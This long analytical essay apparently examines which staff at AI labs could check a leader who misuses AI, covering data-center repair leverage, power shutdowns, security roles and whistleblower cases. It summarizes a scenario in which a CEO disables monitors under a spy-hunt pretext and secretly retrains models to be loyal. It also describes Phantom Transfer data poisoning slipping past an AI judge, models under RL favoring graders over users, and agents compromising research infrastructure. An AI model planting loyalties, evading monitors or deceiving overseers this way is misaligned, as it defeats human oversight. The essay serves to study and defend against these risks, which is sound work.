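Labs also can't yet count on training models to have the disposition they want. Apollo Research reports that its joint work with OpenAI found that, as reinforcement learning went on, models could increasingly favor their graders' preferences over users' instructions or the stated preferences of OpenAI's leadership. The public can't rely on such a model to refuse a leader's orders, even though the leader can't fully rely on it to obey them.

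Someone other than the leader would have to test whether the models refuse unlawful orders. Evaluators could give each new model a realistic order of this kind in the chief executive's name. They would then need proof that the model they tested was the one running in the data center, which requires either technical controls or people with access to the machines.

### Where the views part

How long a role lasts depends on what makes it necessary. Technicians would lose their leverage once robots could do repairs, and nobody knows when that will happen. Leadership could end the code reviewers' leverage in an afternoon with a memo. A legal requirement for human approval would last until a legislature repealed it or a court read it narrowly, so the argument for such requirements is strongest for jobs that AI can already do.

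The bottleneck view explains little about what the remaining people can see. When rules send a decision to a person, that person still sees only what the request contains. Evaluators can in principle see the most, but at OpenAI in late 2026 they had that access for weeks or months at a time and within a narrow scope.

The people these views rely on also differ in what they can do once they know about a problem. A technician's refusal to work harms the lab slowly, while an approver's refusal to sign off harms it immediately. Evaluators can publish their findings, after any redactions. Only a government agency with legal powers can force a lab to withdraw a model, and it can't do so unless someone tells it that the model exists.

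Leaders can try to get around all of these checks, though some attempts are easier to notice than others. If Anthropic expelled METR, the evaluators could tell the public the same day. Hiring a spare crew of technicians would draw less attention because it looks like prudent management. Retraining a model so that it no longer refuses may be the hardest to notice, since at an automated lab the only witnesses might be the AI systems doing the retraining.

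## Data-center, hardware and network staff

Data-center staff seem safer from automation than most of a lab's workers because AI systems can't yet do physical work such as pulling a dead processor out of a rack. Their leverage depends on how fast a data center deteriorates without them. Failure records from large clusters suggest that a lab could go a month without repairs and lose at most a few percent of its computing power, if the electricity and cooling kept working. Building new capacity without these staff would be much harder.

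### The work and where people do it

A training cluster consists of thousands of servers, each usually holding eight GPUs, the processors that do most of the arithmetic. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes Meta's network, in which one layer of switches connects the GPUs in a rack, a second connects the racks in a zone, and a third connects the zones in a building. A cluster of more than 100,000 GPUs doesn't fit in one building, so Meta joins several nearby buildings into a single network.

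Hardware technicians replace failed GPUs, memory, drives, power supplies, cables and optical transceivers, the small modules that convert electrical signals to light and back. Facilities staff run the transformers, batteries, generators, pumps and chillers. Network engineers set the routes that data takes between servers and find faulty links. When a new hall opens, all three groups have to test it, and the first months can be difficult. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), which describes language models trained on a brand-new cluster, warns that new clusters are more likely to contain faulty GPUs.

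Someone has to be on site to reseat a board, change a transceiver or repair a leaking pump, but an engineer can change a switch's settings, restart a server or read its logs from another city. About 11% of job postings for data-center technicians and engineers in 2025 were for remote work, up from 6% in 2024, according to figures from the labor-data firm Lightcast in IT Brew's *How automation is changing the human element in data centers*. The rest were presumably for on-site work.

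### What software already handles

Hardware fails often in a very large cluster. *MCCL* (2026), a paper on networking software, cites an estimate for a cluster of 100,000 GPUs in which each link between a server and its switch lasts five years on average. At that rate, one of 100,000 such links would fail roughly every 26 minutes. A single failure can halt the whole training job, because the GPUs work in step and wait for one another.

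Handling failures once took a lot of staff time. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites research that found it took up 56% of the training time for Meta's earlier OPT model. Smaller teams still do some of this work by hand. Whenever an error interrupted a Salamandra run, someone had to queue a new job.

Meta needed far less human help by the time it trained Llama 3. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that training on 16,384 GPUs stopped 466 times over 54 days. Meta had planned 47 of those stops, and about 78% of the 419 unexpected ones had confirmed or suspected hardware causes. People had to intervene significantly only three times, and the cluster still spent more than 90% of the period on useful training.

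Software handles hardware failures by saving checkpoints, which are copies of the model's state, during training. After a failure, it finds the faulty server, replaces it with a spare and restarts training from the last checkpoint. *LLM360 K2* (2025) describes a similar approach by a much smaller team, which kept four spare machines beside the 60 in use and had hardware problems almost every week.

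Restarts after failures take up more of the training time as clusters grow. On a job with about 32,000 GPUs, Salpekar and colleagues recorded 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day and lost 3–5% of the training time. At 100,000 GPUs, they estimate a failure every 18 minutes, and restarting takes up to ten minutes, which leaves 44% of the time for training. They propose dividing the cluster into replicas, groups of thousands of GPUs that each hold a full copy of the model and train it on different data. When a server fails, its replica drops out and the others keep training. In a test with 98,000 GPUs, this raised the share of time spent training to 80%.

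At ByteDance, much of this seems to happen without people. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) reports that over three months on 9,600 GPUs, the company's system detected 38,236 failures that produced an error signal and 5,948 that did not, or nearly 500 a day in total. The cluster still spent 97% of its time on useful training, which would hardly have been possible if a technician had needed to attend to each failure.

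People still make the hardest diagnoses. A slightly defective chip can produce wrong numbers without reporting an error, which engineers call silent data corruption. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) cites Google's estimate that this happened every week or two while the company trained its Gemini models. At Meta, numerical errors of this general kind interrupted the 32,000-GPU job 37 times, and engineers took several hours to several days to find the causes. In one case, 32 neighboring parameters out of two trillion suddenly jumped to enormous values, and the engineers had to work out which server held them.

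This work is done at a screen, so AI may take over much of it. *L4* (2025) found that 89.9% of the training failures it examined required detailed manual analysis of logs, but the success of OpenAI's agents at monitoring training runs suggests that AI agents read logs fairly well. Meta also has a conventional program that looks for the server responsible when a job hangs. When Meta's engineers deliberately caused about 1,500 failures to test the program, it identified the right server in 97.8% of cases.

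### A month without repairs

Meta attributed 148 of the interruptions at the Llama 3 cluster to faulty GPUs and 72 to the GPUs' main memory. These 220 failures amount to 1.3% of the GPUs in 54 days, or about 9% a year. At that rate, if technicians had stopped replacing parts, about 122 GPUs would have been out of service after 30 days (0.7% of the cluster).

This figure may be too high, because a GPU that has interrupted a job isn't necessarily broken. Some recover after a restart, and a bad machine can interrupt jobs repeatedly before anyone removes it. Meta traced those 37 numerical interruptions to only seven servers. The 32,000-GPU job also had a lower rate of GPU and memory faults, equivalent to about 3% of its GPUs a year if each server held eight.

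But one dead GPU can put seven healthy ones out of use, because the software usually removes the whole server. If all 122 faults were in different eight-GPU servers, the Llama 3 cluster would lose 6% of its GPUs in the month. The table applies a harsher assumption to the newer job, that every hardware-related interruption permanently disables a server. It uses Llama 3's 78% share of interruptions caused by hardware, which the newer job matched.

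| Assumption | GPUs idle after 30 days | GPUs idle after 120 days |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 job: each GPU or memory fault disables one GPU | 0.7% | 3% |
| Llama 3 job: each such fault disables a server of eight | 6% | 21% |
| 32,000-GPU job: each GPU or memory fault disables one GPU | 0.3% | 1% |
| 32,000-GPU job: each hardware-related interruption disables a server | 5% | 19% |

IBM's hardware failure rates fall within this range. According to *ReviveMoE*, the company reported rates of 2–5% a month and said many of the failures needed repair by the vendor.

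Spares would delay the loss further. The K2 team had one spare for every 15 machines in use, and a lab with that proportion could replace every server lost in the first month, even on the harshest assumption in the table. Once the spares ran out, the lab could break up one replica and use its servers to keep the others complete. With 20 replicas, this would reduce its capacity by 5% and keep the other 19 running for most of another month.

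Even without spares, a 120-day walkout would lose the lab between less than one day's output and about two weeks'. In the invented example of the technicians and the approver, the loss was 36 days' output, so that example overstated the technicians' leverage. Their refusal to repair servers would barely affect a secret project that took ten days, and might not affect a three-month one much.

### Faults that stop a whole hall

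These calculations leave out equipment that thousands of servers share, such as power and cooling systems. If either fails, every GPU in the hall may stop.

*Global Data Center Survey 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) covers more than 800 data-center owners and operators surveyed by the Uptime Institute, which certifies data centers. In the previous three years, 47% of the organizations had an outage with a noticeable impact. If such outages occur at random and at a constant rate, an organization has a little under a 2% chance of having one in any given month. Power was the most common cause, named by 56% of the 85 respondents who gave the cause of their most recent outage.

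That 2% applies to organizations whose staff were at work. Among those that had an outage, 89% said better management, processes or configuration would have prevented it, which suggests the risk would be higher if nobody did the maintenance.

Operators install duplicate equipment so that the first failure is harmless. In the survey, 44% most commonly had two complete sets of power equipment, and 40% had one unit more than they needed. But only a repair restores the protection after a failure. For example, a hall that needs ten pumps might have eleven, each of which fails once in five years on average. If nobody repairs them, the chance that at least two will have failed is about 1% after 30 days and 15% after 120. With two pumps gone, the hall has to reduce its load or stop. The mechanics' absence may therefore go unnoticed for months and then suddenly disrupt operations.

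Network faults can also affect far more than the part that fails. A worn transceiver may keep working at a lower speed, and in a job where every GPU waits for the slowest, it can slow down thousands of them. *MCCL* notes that such slowdowns can persist through thousands of training steps. Meta has tools for finding the faulty parts, but someone eventually has to replace them. A wrong setting sent to every switch could stop the whole cluster, so a few network engineers who never enter the building can do more harm than a large crew of technicians, and can also fix it faster.

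### New halls need many more people

A lab depends on far more people to expand than to keep its existing machines running. Fortune (2026) described Hyperion, the data center Meta is building in rural Louisiana, as a site up to five miles long with thousands of workers and machinery running around the clock. Most of the workers will leave when the buildings are finished, but Meta can't use the new capacity until then.

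A refusal by these workers would leave the lab further below its planned computing power than a refusal by repair technicians would. If a lab plans to double its computing power every year and installation stops completely while the old machines keep running, it is about 5.5% below its planned capacity after 30 days, 20% below after 120 days and 50% below after a year. These shortfalls are close to the worst cases in the repair table, and spares can't reduce them.

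A lab still depends on these staff after it stops growing. Operators in the Uptime survey replaced their servers about every 41 months, or 29% of the fleet each year, which is roughly three times the yearly rate of GPU and memory faults at the Llama 3 cluster. The survey covers ordinary data centers as well as AI ones, but AI chips improve quickly enough that labs have good reason to replace theirs at least as often.

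Machines are making some of the construction faster. In a pilot with one large cloud company, a drilling robot made more than 90,000 holes and shortened ten data-center projects by an average of about eight weeks each, according to its makers' figures in Data Center Frontier's *How Robotics Is Re-Engineering Data Center Construction and Operations*. Electricians, pipefitters and cablers still have to fit out the building after the holes are drilled.

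Stopping expansion gives workers leverage over a leader who is racing a competitor or needs more computing power to carry out a plan, but not over one who can carry out the plan on machines that are already running.

### Too few staff, and many who leave

In a 2026 survey by Donnellan and colleagues, 53% of data-center operators had difficulty finding qualified candidates, up from 46% a year earlier, and a third were losing staff to other employers. The share reporting a shortage of electrical skills had risen by 13 percentage points since 2023, to 38%. Large AI sites add to the demand for these skills because they need so much new electrical equipment.

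In an earlier survey, Uptime Institute's *Staffing crisis persists as colos struggle to retain junior operators* (2025), junior facilities staff were both the scarcest and the most likely to quit, especially at colocation companies, which rent out space in their data centers. Hiring was among the greatest challenges for 37% of respondents, behind slow deliveries from manufacturers (42%) and cost-cutting (40%). In more detailed results from Uptime, 55% of operators had increased salary spending over the previous year.

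Scarcity should help staff bargain for better pay, but it helps much less with restraining leadership. Constant turnover means that operators are used to running with vacancies and that fewer colleagues have known each other long enough to plan a refusal together. A frontier lab can also outbid an ordinary data center for the people it wants, although replacing a whole crew at once is harder than filling one job at a time. Many of these staff will work for a landlord or contractor rather than the lab.

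### Robots and automatic controls

Meta has been trying to automate repairs as well. TechRepublic's *Meta Tests Robot Technicians* (2026), summarizing a WIRED investigation, says a pair of two-armed robots has been practicing cabling at a Meta site in Iowa since June 2025. Meta is also testing a robotic arm that restarts servers and, in Ohio, machines that reseat components. One worker said a successful cabling robot could eventually remove up to 80% of the work in some roles.

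In August 2026, the robots were still slower than technicians and worked under supervision. Meta has acknowledged internally that they aren't equipped for the dense cabling of Nvidia's GB300 systems. Meta's simpler inventory robots struggle with corners and cables, and their grayscale cameras can't distinguish a green indicator light from a red one. Helen Oleynikova, who runs a robotics company, told WIRED that the industry had "a lot of pilots and demos, but no provable working solution."

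Other companies are working on easier parts of the problem. Jacobs reports in *Data centers are turning to $200,000 robot dogs to guard the facilities* that Novva Data Centers uses four-legged robots at its main site in Utah to look for overheating equipment and alert technicians. SoftBank has designed a server rack without cables so that robots can install servers and swap faulty ones, according to Robotics and Automation News. This may be the quicker route, because a robot that can't handle a bundle of cables might still be able to slide a server into a slot. But data centers would need people to replace the existing racks.

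Operators are also reluctant to let AI control data-center equipment. In the 2026 Uptime survey, 71% would trust a properly trained system to analyze sensor readings and alarms, but only 31% would let it adjust settings such as cooling temperatures within fixed limits, and 16% would let it change the configuration of electrical or mechanical equipment, up from 14% in 2025. Frontier labs may well be more willing than the average operator to hand over control, since they have better models and more to gain.

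Judging by Meta's trials, technicians will probably still be doing most physical repairs in March 2028, OpenAI's target date for an automated researcher. But if automated research also speeds up robotics, robots could replace the technicians soon after AI replaces the researchers.

### What technicians can see

A technician who replaces a GPU needs to know which rack it is in and what part to bring. The technician can't tell from this whether the server was training an ordinary chatbot or a model secretly loyal to the chief executive. A large model is also spread over many GPUs during training, so no single server holds anything a person could recognize.

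Facilities staff have a somewhat better view of what is running. Meta found that when tens of thousands of GPUs start, stop or pause together, the data center's power use can change by tens of megawatts within moments. Someone watching the meters could tell that a very large training run had begun and, if it wasn't on the schedule, might ask why. A side project on 1% of the machines would be much harder to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations. The Llama 3 cluster's speed, for example, varied by 1–2% over the day because midday heat slowed its chips.

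The engineers who look for silent data corruption come closest to the model itself. But they search for values that make no sense, like the 32 parameters that suddenly jumped, and the parameters of a model with a secret loyalty would look ordinary. They would be more likely to notice something wrong if they asked what data a job was using, but they have little reason to ask that when looking for a broken chip.

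Staff who handle the hardware make better witnesses when a leader wants to keep machines secret. Someone has to wire a group of racks so that the usual monitoring doesn't cover them, install servers at an address that appears on no company list, or carry drives out of a building. These workers may not know what the equipment is for, but they know that it exists and where it is. That would help an investigator who already suspected something, so it matters whether technicians know whom to tell.

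### Switching off a hall

If staff refuse to repair servers, leadership has weeks to respond, but anyone who can reach the right breakers can cut power to a data hall immediately. Leadership can cancel a software engineer's access from anywhere, but it may have to send somebody to the building to restore power.

Staff who switch off a building could still have only a limited effect. Meta places the replicas of its largest training jobs in different buildings, so that a fault in one doesn't stop the others. If five equal buildings shared a job and staff switched off one, training would pause briefly and then continue at four-fifths of its earlier speed. Staff would have to act in all five to stop the job. Even then, it could resume from roughly where it left off, because the checkpoints would still be in storage. A leader who only wanted to use a finished model would need far fewer machines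 than were needed to train it, and could run a copy at another site.

The shutdown might not last long either. An engineer elsewhere can turn the power back on if the controls allow it. A technician could keep a hall's power off for longer by padlocking the breaker in the off position, as electricians often do while they work, but guards could remove the lock and make the technician leave.

A technician who did this would also be taking a big risk on a suspicion that could be wrong and that he probably couldn't check beforehand. At an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, stopping 100,000 GPUs for a day wastes $4.8 million, and other customers who rely on the same hall could suffer too. An abrupt cut may damage equipment, and a court might see it as sabotage. Few people would do this alone, and they probably shouldn't.

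The breakers are more useful to someone who has both evidence and authority. Suppose a board dismisses a chief executive who then refuses to hand over the passwords, and the lab's AI systems continue to obey him. Facilities staff who follow the board's orders can stop those systems without a password by cutting the power. They need to know in advance who may give the order and how to confirm that it is genuine. The board must also be able to reach the staff of every building where the systems run, including rented ones.

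It also requires that people still control the electricity. OpenAI's shutdown of its training service in July 2026 was a quicker way to stop work across many machines, but a chief executive who controls the software can reverse that kind of shutdown. He can't use software to close a breaker that a person has to close. A lab that let its AI systems operate the breakers and pumps would lose this safeguard even if it kept every technician.

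## Security staff as guardians of leadership or checks on it

Security staff can protect a lab's leader from the rest of the company, or they can protect the company when its leader is the threat. Their role depends largely on whose orders they follow and how much they know at the time. If a technician padlocks a breaker to stop an improper project, the lab's guards will probably confront the technician soon afterwards. But if the board has just dismissed the chief executive, the same guards may have to let the technician in and keep the chief executive out.

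### Doors, credentials, logs and investigations

Security staff do several jobs with different powers. Guards decide who enters a building and can escort people out. Access administrators control the accounts and permissions that let someone open training data, start a job on a cluster or copy model weights. Incident responders use logs of what each account did on each machine, and can freeze accounts or disconnect systems when something looks wrong. Insider-threat investigators look into employees the company suspects of theft, spying or sabotage. They usually work in secret and can often read records about colleagues that few others may see.

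| Role | What the person may learn | How leadership could get around a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Guard | Who came in and what they carried out | Call another guard |
| Access administrator | Who wants access to what, and the reason given | Ask another administrator |
| Incident responder | What an account did once it had access | Declare a false alarm or restrict the logs |
| Insider-threat investigator | The whole pattern, if the case covers executives | Close the case |

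Access administrators have the most immediate power over a plot to alter a model, because changing a training run doesn't require physical entry. They can refuse access beforehand, whereas incident responders usually find out after someone has already used an account to act. But administrators often know only the reason the requester chooses to give.

An investigator could reconstruct what happened by comparing the request with what the account later did. But investigating an executive requires permission, and in many companies that permission would have to come from an executive.

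### Machines watch and people approve

AI will probably take over surveillance before the rest of security work. According to Security Management's *From Guards to Guardians*, machines will do more of the monitoring, patrolling and sorting of alarms, while people interpret the results and decide how to respond. For example, software that compares weeks of video can detect a man who loiters near a different loading dock every Friday afternoon, each time in a different uniform, a pattern that no single patrol officer sees. The lead author is a vice president at Allied Universal, a guard company, so she has a commercial interest in predicting that people will keep an important role.

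A lab has more to watch than a warehouse, and most of it is text. Under the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) effective from July, Anthropic plans to collect logs of all its critical AI development and have AI analyze them. The AI would look for security threats, training data that conflicts with the company's published principles, and worrying behavior by insiders. Anthropic counts both its people and its AI systems as insiders.

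Software could grant access too, and companies already let it handle many routine permissions. But a lab has good reason to keep people in charge of the most sensitive permissions. If an AI system could grant access to the model weights, a model with bad aims could give that access to itself or another model. Labs also want a person to be accountable for the decision. Still, leadership chooses whether to require human approval, and it could later drop the requirement.

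People also receive the alerts that the monitors rate as serious. Because so few of Anthropic's flagged transcripts reach a person, the filter's settings matter more than the courage of whoever reads them.

Monitors may also miss a planted loyalty even when they can see the data that planted it. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) describes Phantom Transfer, a technique for corrupting the examples used in the last stages of training. An AI judge given an exact description of the attack and its intended behavior still failed to filter out the corrupted examples. Security staff may therefore learn more from a record of who changed the data, and who allowed it, than from the data itself.

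### A spy hunt as a pretext

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, describes how a leader might get past such a system in *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*. The story is set in 2027 at a fictional lab, OpenBrain, where AI systems do most of the research. Its chief executive fears he will soon lose control of the company to the government. He has private access to a model that never refuses a request and keeps no record of the conversation, and he asks it whether he could make the lab's other models secretly loyal to him.

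According to the model, the chief executive's main obstacle is the lab's monitoring. AI monitors check the development process for suspicious activity and report it to people on the security and alignment teams. The lab set them up mainly to catch spies and hackers. To get past them, the chief executive needs access to certain databases and computers, and he needs some monitors and logs temporarily switched off.

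He already holds many administrative permissions, some of which he has quietly collected over the previous month. To get the rest, he uses the lab's recent discovery of Chinese spies as cover. He tells a few submissive employees on the security and alignment teams that he is running a confidential investigation into insider threats, and they discreetly grant him access at his request. Nobody else looks, because the teams are busy, frightened of spies and no longer talking to each other much. His AI systems then retrain the lab's models on corrupted data.

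Later that year the government sets up an oversight committee and takes away his special access. By then the next model is already loyal to him, and it passes that loyalty to its successor.

The chief executive can get help from honest employees who believe they are helping to catch spies, work in which secrecy is normal. An administrator who found a request suspicious would normally take it to the investigators, but the chief executive says he is acting for them. A real emergency would make the request sound just as reasonable. When OpenAI found in July 2026 that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, for example, urgent and unexplained changes to access permissions would have surprised few employees.

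The leader can also choose whom he asks. Suppose any administrator at a lab can grant the access alone, and each has a 10% chance (an invented figure) of doing so without asking questions. The chance that at least one would is 27% with three administrators and 88% with twenty. A larger security team can therefore make the plot easier, unless administrators see what access the others have granted. The leader still has to guess correctly who will agree, because everyone who refuses becomes a witness.

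#### How likely the AI Futures Project thinks this is

Members of the AI Futures Project put the chance of a chief executive using AI to become dictator at between 2% and 20%, if AI systems don't take over themselves. If the chance of an AI takeover were 50%, the overall probability would be between 1% and 10%. The estimates are higher when they also include a small group seizing power.

The scenario itself depends on four assumptions:

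- Developers can reliably give their AI systems the goals they want.
- Checking which goals a system has is harder, so nobody catches the plot.
- One company and one country are well ahead of everyone else.
- The chief executive wants power and takes the opportunity.

The paper acknowledges a tension between the first two. If nobody can tell what goals a model has, the chief executive can't be sure his own instructions worked. The paper suggests, as Daniel Filan did on AXRP, that this doubt might deter some people from trying.

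The story also openly depends on weak internal controls. According to the paper, a better-run company would apply the rule that people get only the access their work requires to the chief executive too, and one person's approval would not be enough to give him sensitive access. It also favors monitoring with many independent layers, so that no single person or AI system understands all of it. Outside evaluators with standing access, such as the METR team at Anthropic, would make it harder for a leader to assume that nobody else is looking. They might still miss that monitors had been off for only a few days, unless someone recorded the interruption where the leader couldn't delete it.

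### Guards strong enough to remove the ruler

A guard strong enough to protect a ruler is also strong enough to overthrow him, but a weaker guard leaves him exposed to his other enemies. Political scientists call this the guardianship dilemma. *The Guardianship Dilemma* (McMahon and Slantchev, 2015) presents a simple model of it and concludes that the usual account of the dilemma is wrong.

In their model, a ruler gives a general a quantity of military resources, *m*. The general may attempt a coup or stay loyal, and whoever then controls the army must fight an outside enemy of strength *T*. A general of ordinary competence beats an opponent of strength *x* with probability *m*/(*m* + *x*). The ruler's own defenses have strength 1. A general who stays loyal and beats the enemy gets a benefit *b*, which is less than 1. One who seizes power and then beats the enemy gets 1. Attempting a coup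 lowers his payoff by *c* whether or not it succeeds, and he gets no benefit if he loses to either the ruler or the enemy.

The general therefore rebels if

*m*/(*m* + *T*) × [*m*/(*m* + 1) − *b*] > *c*.

A general gains less from taking over his country as its enemy gets stronger, and very little if the country is about to lose a war. A serious threat therefore tends to keep him loyal.

Suppose *b* is 0.5, *c* is 0.1 and the general has three units of resources, which gives him a 75% chance of winning a coup. He rebels if the enemy's strength is 1, because rebellion is worth 0.46 to him and loyalty 0.38. If the enemy's strength is 6, he stays loyal, because rebellion is then worth only 0.15 and loyalty 0.17. A ruler who knows the enemy's strength can choose resources and rewards that keep the general loyal.

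A general becomes a danger to the ruler when he knows more about the enemy than the ruler does. A ruler who expects a strong enemy might give the general three units. If the general knows that the enemy is weak, he rebels. Giving him only one unit would keep him loyal in both cases, but the ruler would then beat a strong enemy only 14% of the time. McMahon and Slantchev conclude that uncertainty about a threat makes guards dangerous more than the threat itself does.

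Guards can also be disloyal without staging a coup, by declining to defend a ruler against a popular uprising or rebellion, as Paine points out in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma* (2022). He argues that dictators fear competent armies mainly for this reason. A competent army often survives a change of regime intact, so it has less motive to save the old ruler.

#### Rival forces

Many rulers respond by creating a second armed force, such as a presidential guard, to balance the army. The political scientist Erica De Bruin studied this practice in *Preventing Coups d'état* (2018), using 16 case studies and data on security forces across countries and over time. She found that coups against rulers with rival forces were less likely to succeed, mainly because some soldiers had an incentive to resist the coup and less because the forces had difficulty coordinating.

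Rival forces did not reduce the number of coup attempts, however, and creating a new force raised the odds of an attempt in the following year. In an interview for Hamilton College's *De Bruin Book Addresses Hot Topic*, De Bruin said that a rival force can provoke a coup by causing resentment in the army, and that it makes an attempt more likely to become a civil war. The evidence that new forces provoke coups is weaker. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d’État* notes that De Bruin acknowledges she cannot rule out that rulers who already face a high risk of a coup are the ones who create new forces.

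### What carries over to a company

A lab's head of security has far less to gain from a coup than a general does. Locking the chief executive out of every system would not make the head of security chief executive, because the board appoints the next one and a court can order access restored. In the model, a successful coup would therefore be worth far less than 1. There is also no good reason to expect De Bruin's findings about resentful soldiers or civil wars to hold for companies, since her data come from states and a company's staff can resign.

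Paine's version fits a company much better. If a board dismisses a chief executive who won't leave, security staff can remove him by doing their ordinary work for the board, revoking his credentials and letting his successor in. They also have a fairly good chance of keeping their jobs, because the next chief executive will need guards and administrators too. A leader planning to defy a board would therefore have reason to fill these posts with people who would lose everything if he were removed.

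Knowing about the threat also gives an advantage in the AI Futures story, but there the leader holds it. McMahon and Slantchev's general knows more about the enemy than the ruler does. OpenBrain's chief executive says he knows something about spies that his security staff can't check, and they obey because they are uncertain. His cover story would be much harder to use if two people outside his control had to confirm that an investigation existed before anyone granted access for it.

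De Bruin's result about why coups fail also suggests that a second security team needs people who have a reason to resist and don't owe their jobs to the plotter, but doesn't need to be strong enough to defeat the first team. A chief executive could use this against a board by setting up a personal security office that answers only to him, and a board could use it against a chief executive by appointing a few auditors of its own who can read the access logs and whom he can't dismiss. Security departments often dislike such auditors and can be slow to help them, though that is a much smaller problem than a mutiny.

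### Two who reported and one who concealed

Real security chiefs have ended up on both sides.

Peiter Zatko, a well-known hacker nicknamed Mudge, became Twitter's head of security in late 2020. The company dismissed him in January 2022. That July he sent a complaint to federal agencies, including the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates what companies tell investors. He alleged that far too many employees had access to Twitter's live systems and user data, and that executives had misled regulators about security. He also alleged that executives had told him to brief the board orally rather than give it a detailed written report, and to select data that made the company's progress look better than it was. Twitter called his account inaccurate and said it had dismissed him for ineffective leadership and poor performance. Zatko testified to a Senate committee in September 2022.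 Elon Musk, who was trying to get out of buying Twitter, added the allegations to his legal case but completed the purchase in October.

Attaullah Baig says he was head of security at WhatsApp, which Meta owns. NDTV's *Ex-WhatsApp Executive Sues Meta Over Alleged Security Failures* (2025) reports his claim that about 1,500 engineers had unrestricted access to user data and could move or steal it without leaving a trace. He says he repeatedly raised this with senior executives, including Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. Citing his lawsuit, Bloomberg Government's *Ousted WhatsApp Security Exec Sues Meta After Whistleblowing* (2025) reports that Meta dismissed him in February 2025, less than two months after he told Zuckerberg that he had gone to the SEC. Meta says he performed poorly and has exaggerated his role, and that the Labor Department agency that handled his first complaint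 found no retaliation.

The court spent much of 2026 deciding whether Baig's suit could go ahead. In March a judge dismissed it but let him try again, because he had not adequately alleged that he reported violations of SEC rules or the elements of fraud (Bloomberg Law, *Meta Defeats Ex-Cybersecurity Leader’s Retaliation Lawsuit*, 2026). In September the court accepted part of a new version (Berg, *Meta Trims But Can't End Cybersecurity Pro's Retaliation Suit*, 2026). Meta then argued that Baig still hadn't shown that the managers responsible for the alleged retaliation knew about his reports (Eslinger, *Meta Wants Ex-WhatsApp Security Head's Suit Axed For Good*, 2026). On November 27 the judge ruled that Meta and three executives must face the claim, because Baig had plausibly alleged that they knew or suspected he had made the reports (Eslinger, *Meta Must Face Ex-WhatsApp Security Head's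 Retaliation Suit*, 2026). No court has yet decided whether his allegations are true.

Joe Sullivan, Uber's chief security officer and a former federal prosecutor, concealed a data breach that he could have reported. In November 2016 hackers told him they had taken data on millions of the company's passengers and drivers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, was already investigating an earlier breach at Uber, and Sullivan had testified to the agency days before. Uber paid the hackers $100,000 through a program meant to reward people who report security flaws. It also had them sign agreements that falsely stated they had taken no data.

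Sullivan told the chief executive, Travis Kalanick, about the hack, but not the FTC. When a new chief executive asked about it in 2017, Sullivan misled him. The new management learned the truth, disclosed the breach and dismissed Sullivan. A jury convicted him in October 2022 of obstructing the FTC's investigation and of concealing a felony. A judge sentenced him to three years' probation in 2023, and an appeals court upheld the conviction in March 2025. Prosecutors did not charge Kalanick.

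All three cases concern data breaches and access to user data, much smaller matters than a secret plan to control a lab's models. They also became public, and nobody knows how often a security chief quietly refuses an executive's request and keeps the job. But Sullivan's conviction gives security chiefs a strong personal reason not to hide things from a regulator, though they also have reason to hesitate before going to one after what happened to Zatko and Baig.

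### Whom the security chief answers to

Most of the time, a security chief can do the job better by reporting directly to the chief executive. Security measures slow other teams down, and when those teams complain, the security chief needs the backing of someone who can overrule them. But the arrangement fails when the security chief needs to restrain the chief executive, who can replace him and may control what the board hears from the department. If Zatko's account is right, Twitter's executives kept him from telling the directors as much as he wanted to when he was security chief.

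The security chief's line to the board helps only if he can send directors a written report that no executive has edited, and if the directors, not the chief executive, decide whether to dismiss him. The directors also have to read the report in time. In the AI Futures scenario, the chief executive gives the order in August, and the loyalty is embedded by the time the next model comes online. A board that hears about suspicious access once a quarter would learn of an incident about six weeks later on average, and up to three months later.

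Anthropic has a partial version of such a line. Its staff can anonymously report breaches of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* to a choice of at least two recipients, including the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, and an executive who does not report to that officer. The board receives an update every quarter, and the company promises to notify it promptly of any confirmed report that involves a material safety risk. If a report concerns the Responsible Scaling Officer, at least one recipient must be a director. The policy's governance rules contain no matching provision for the chief executive, so someone with evidence against him might find that both recipients work for him.

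Outside agencies don't work for the chief executive, but they are slow, and they need a law that covers the problem. The judge first dismissed Baig's case partly because he or she thought Baig's reports about cybersecurity did not relate to internal accounting controls, according to Law360's *Baig v. Meta Platforms, Inc. et al*. An administrator's report that a chief executive had switched off the monitors on a training run would have even less to do with accounting. That administrator might not have to rely on securities law, because California's 2025 law on frontier AI protects some lab employees who report catastrophic risks. But switching off the monitors might not clearly be a crime. Banerjee and Aarne say that, as far as they know, no court has tested whether the main US computer-crime law applies to employees who subvert a model using access they legitimately have.

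An employee who goes to a regulator in secret gives leadership no warning, but Meta's argument about what its managers knew suggests that he may later struggle to prove that the managers who dismissed him knew about it. Baig told Zuckerberg, which made it easier to argue that Meta knew. In a case like OpenBrain's, telling the chief executive would also give him time to turn the logs back on and remove the evidence.

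Ordinary security failures should go to the chief executive, who can fix them quickly. Suspicions about the chief executive should go to a named director, with a copy of the logs that the chief executive can't alter, and then to an outside body if the director does nothing. The lab also has to decide in advance what staff should do when the board and the chief executive give opposite orders. When OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive in 2023, most of the staff took his side. An administrator ordered to cancel his access would have needed to know whether the board had the authority to give that order, whatever other staff thought of the dismissal.

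### Whether executives count as insiders

A security plan can protect a lab against its leadership only if its writers considered leadership a possible threat. Banerjee and Aarne think they should, and list "executive insiders" as a group that needs particular scrutiny, because senior leaders can often override security controls, can present unusual access as a business need and may influence the reviews that would examine it. They consider insider attacks on AI systems moderately likely, and attacks by foreign states the most likely. They also warn that junior researchers who work directly on training pose a risk, because they have hands-on access and attract less attention than executives. They recommend that labs strengthen their insider-threat programs.

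In May 2025, Anthropic activated a set of protections called the ASL-3 Security Standard. The standard covered basic insider risk, meaning risk from people without access to the systems that process model weights. Anyone who had such access, or could request it for a limited time, was a "sophisticated insider". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* page records that the company amended a footnote that month to exclude all sophisticated insiders from the threats the standard covered. Previously, it had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders compromised by a state. The amended standard would not have covered a chief executive who could request access to the weights, or many engineers.

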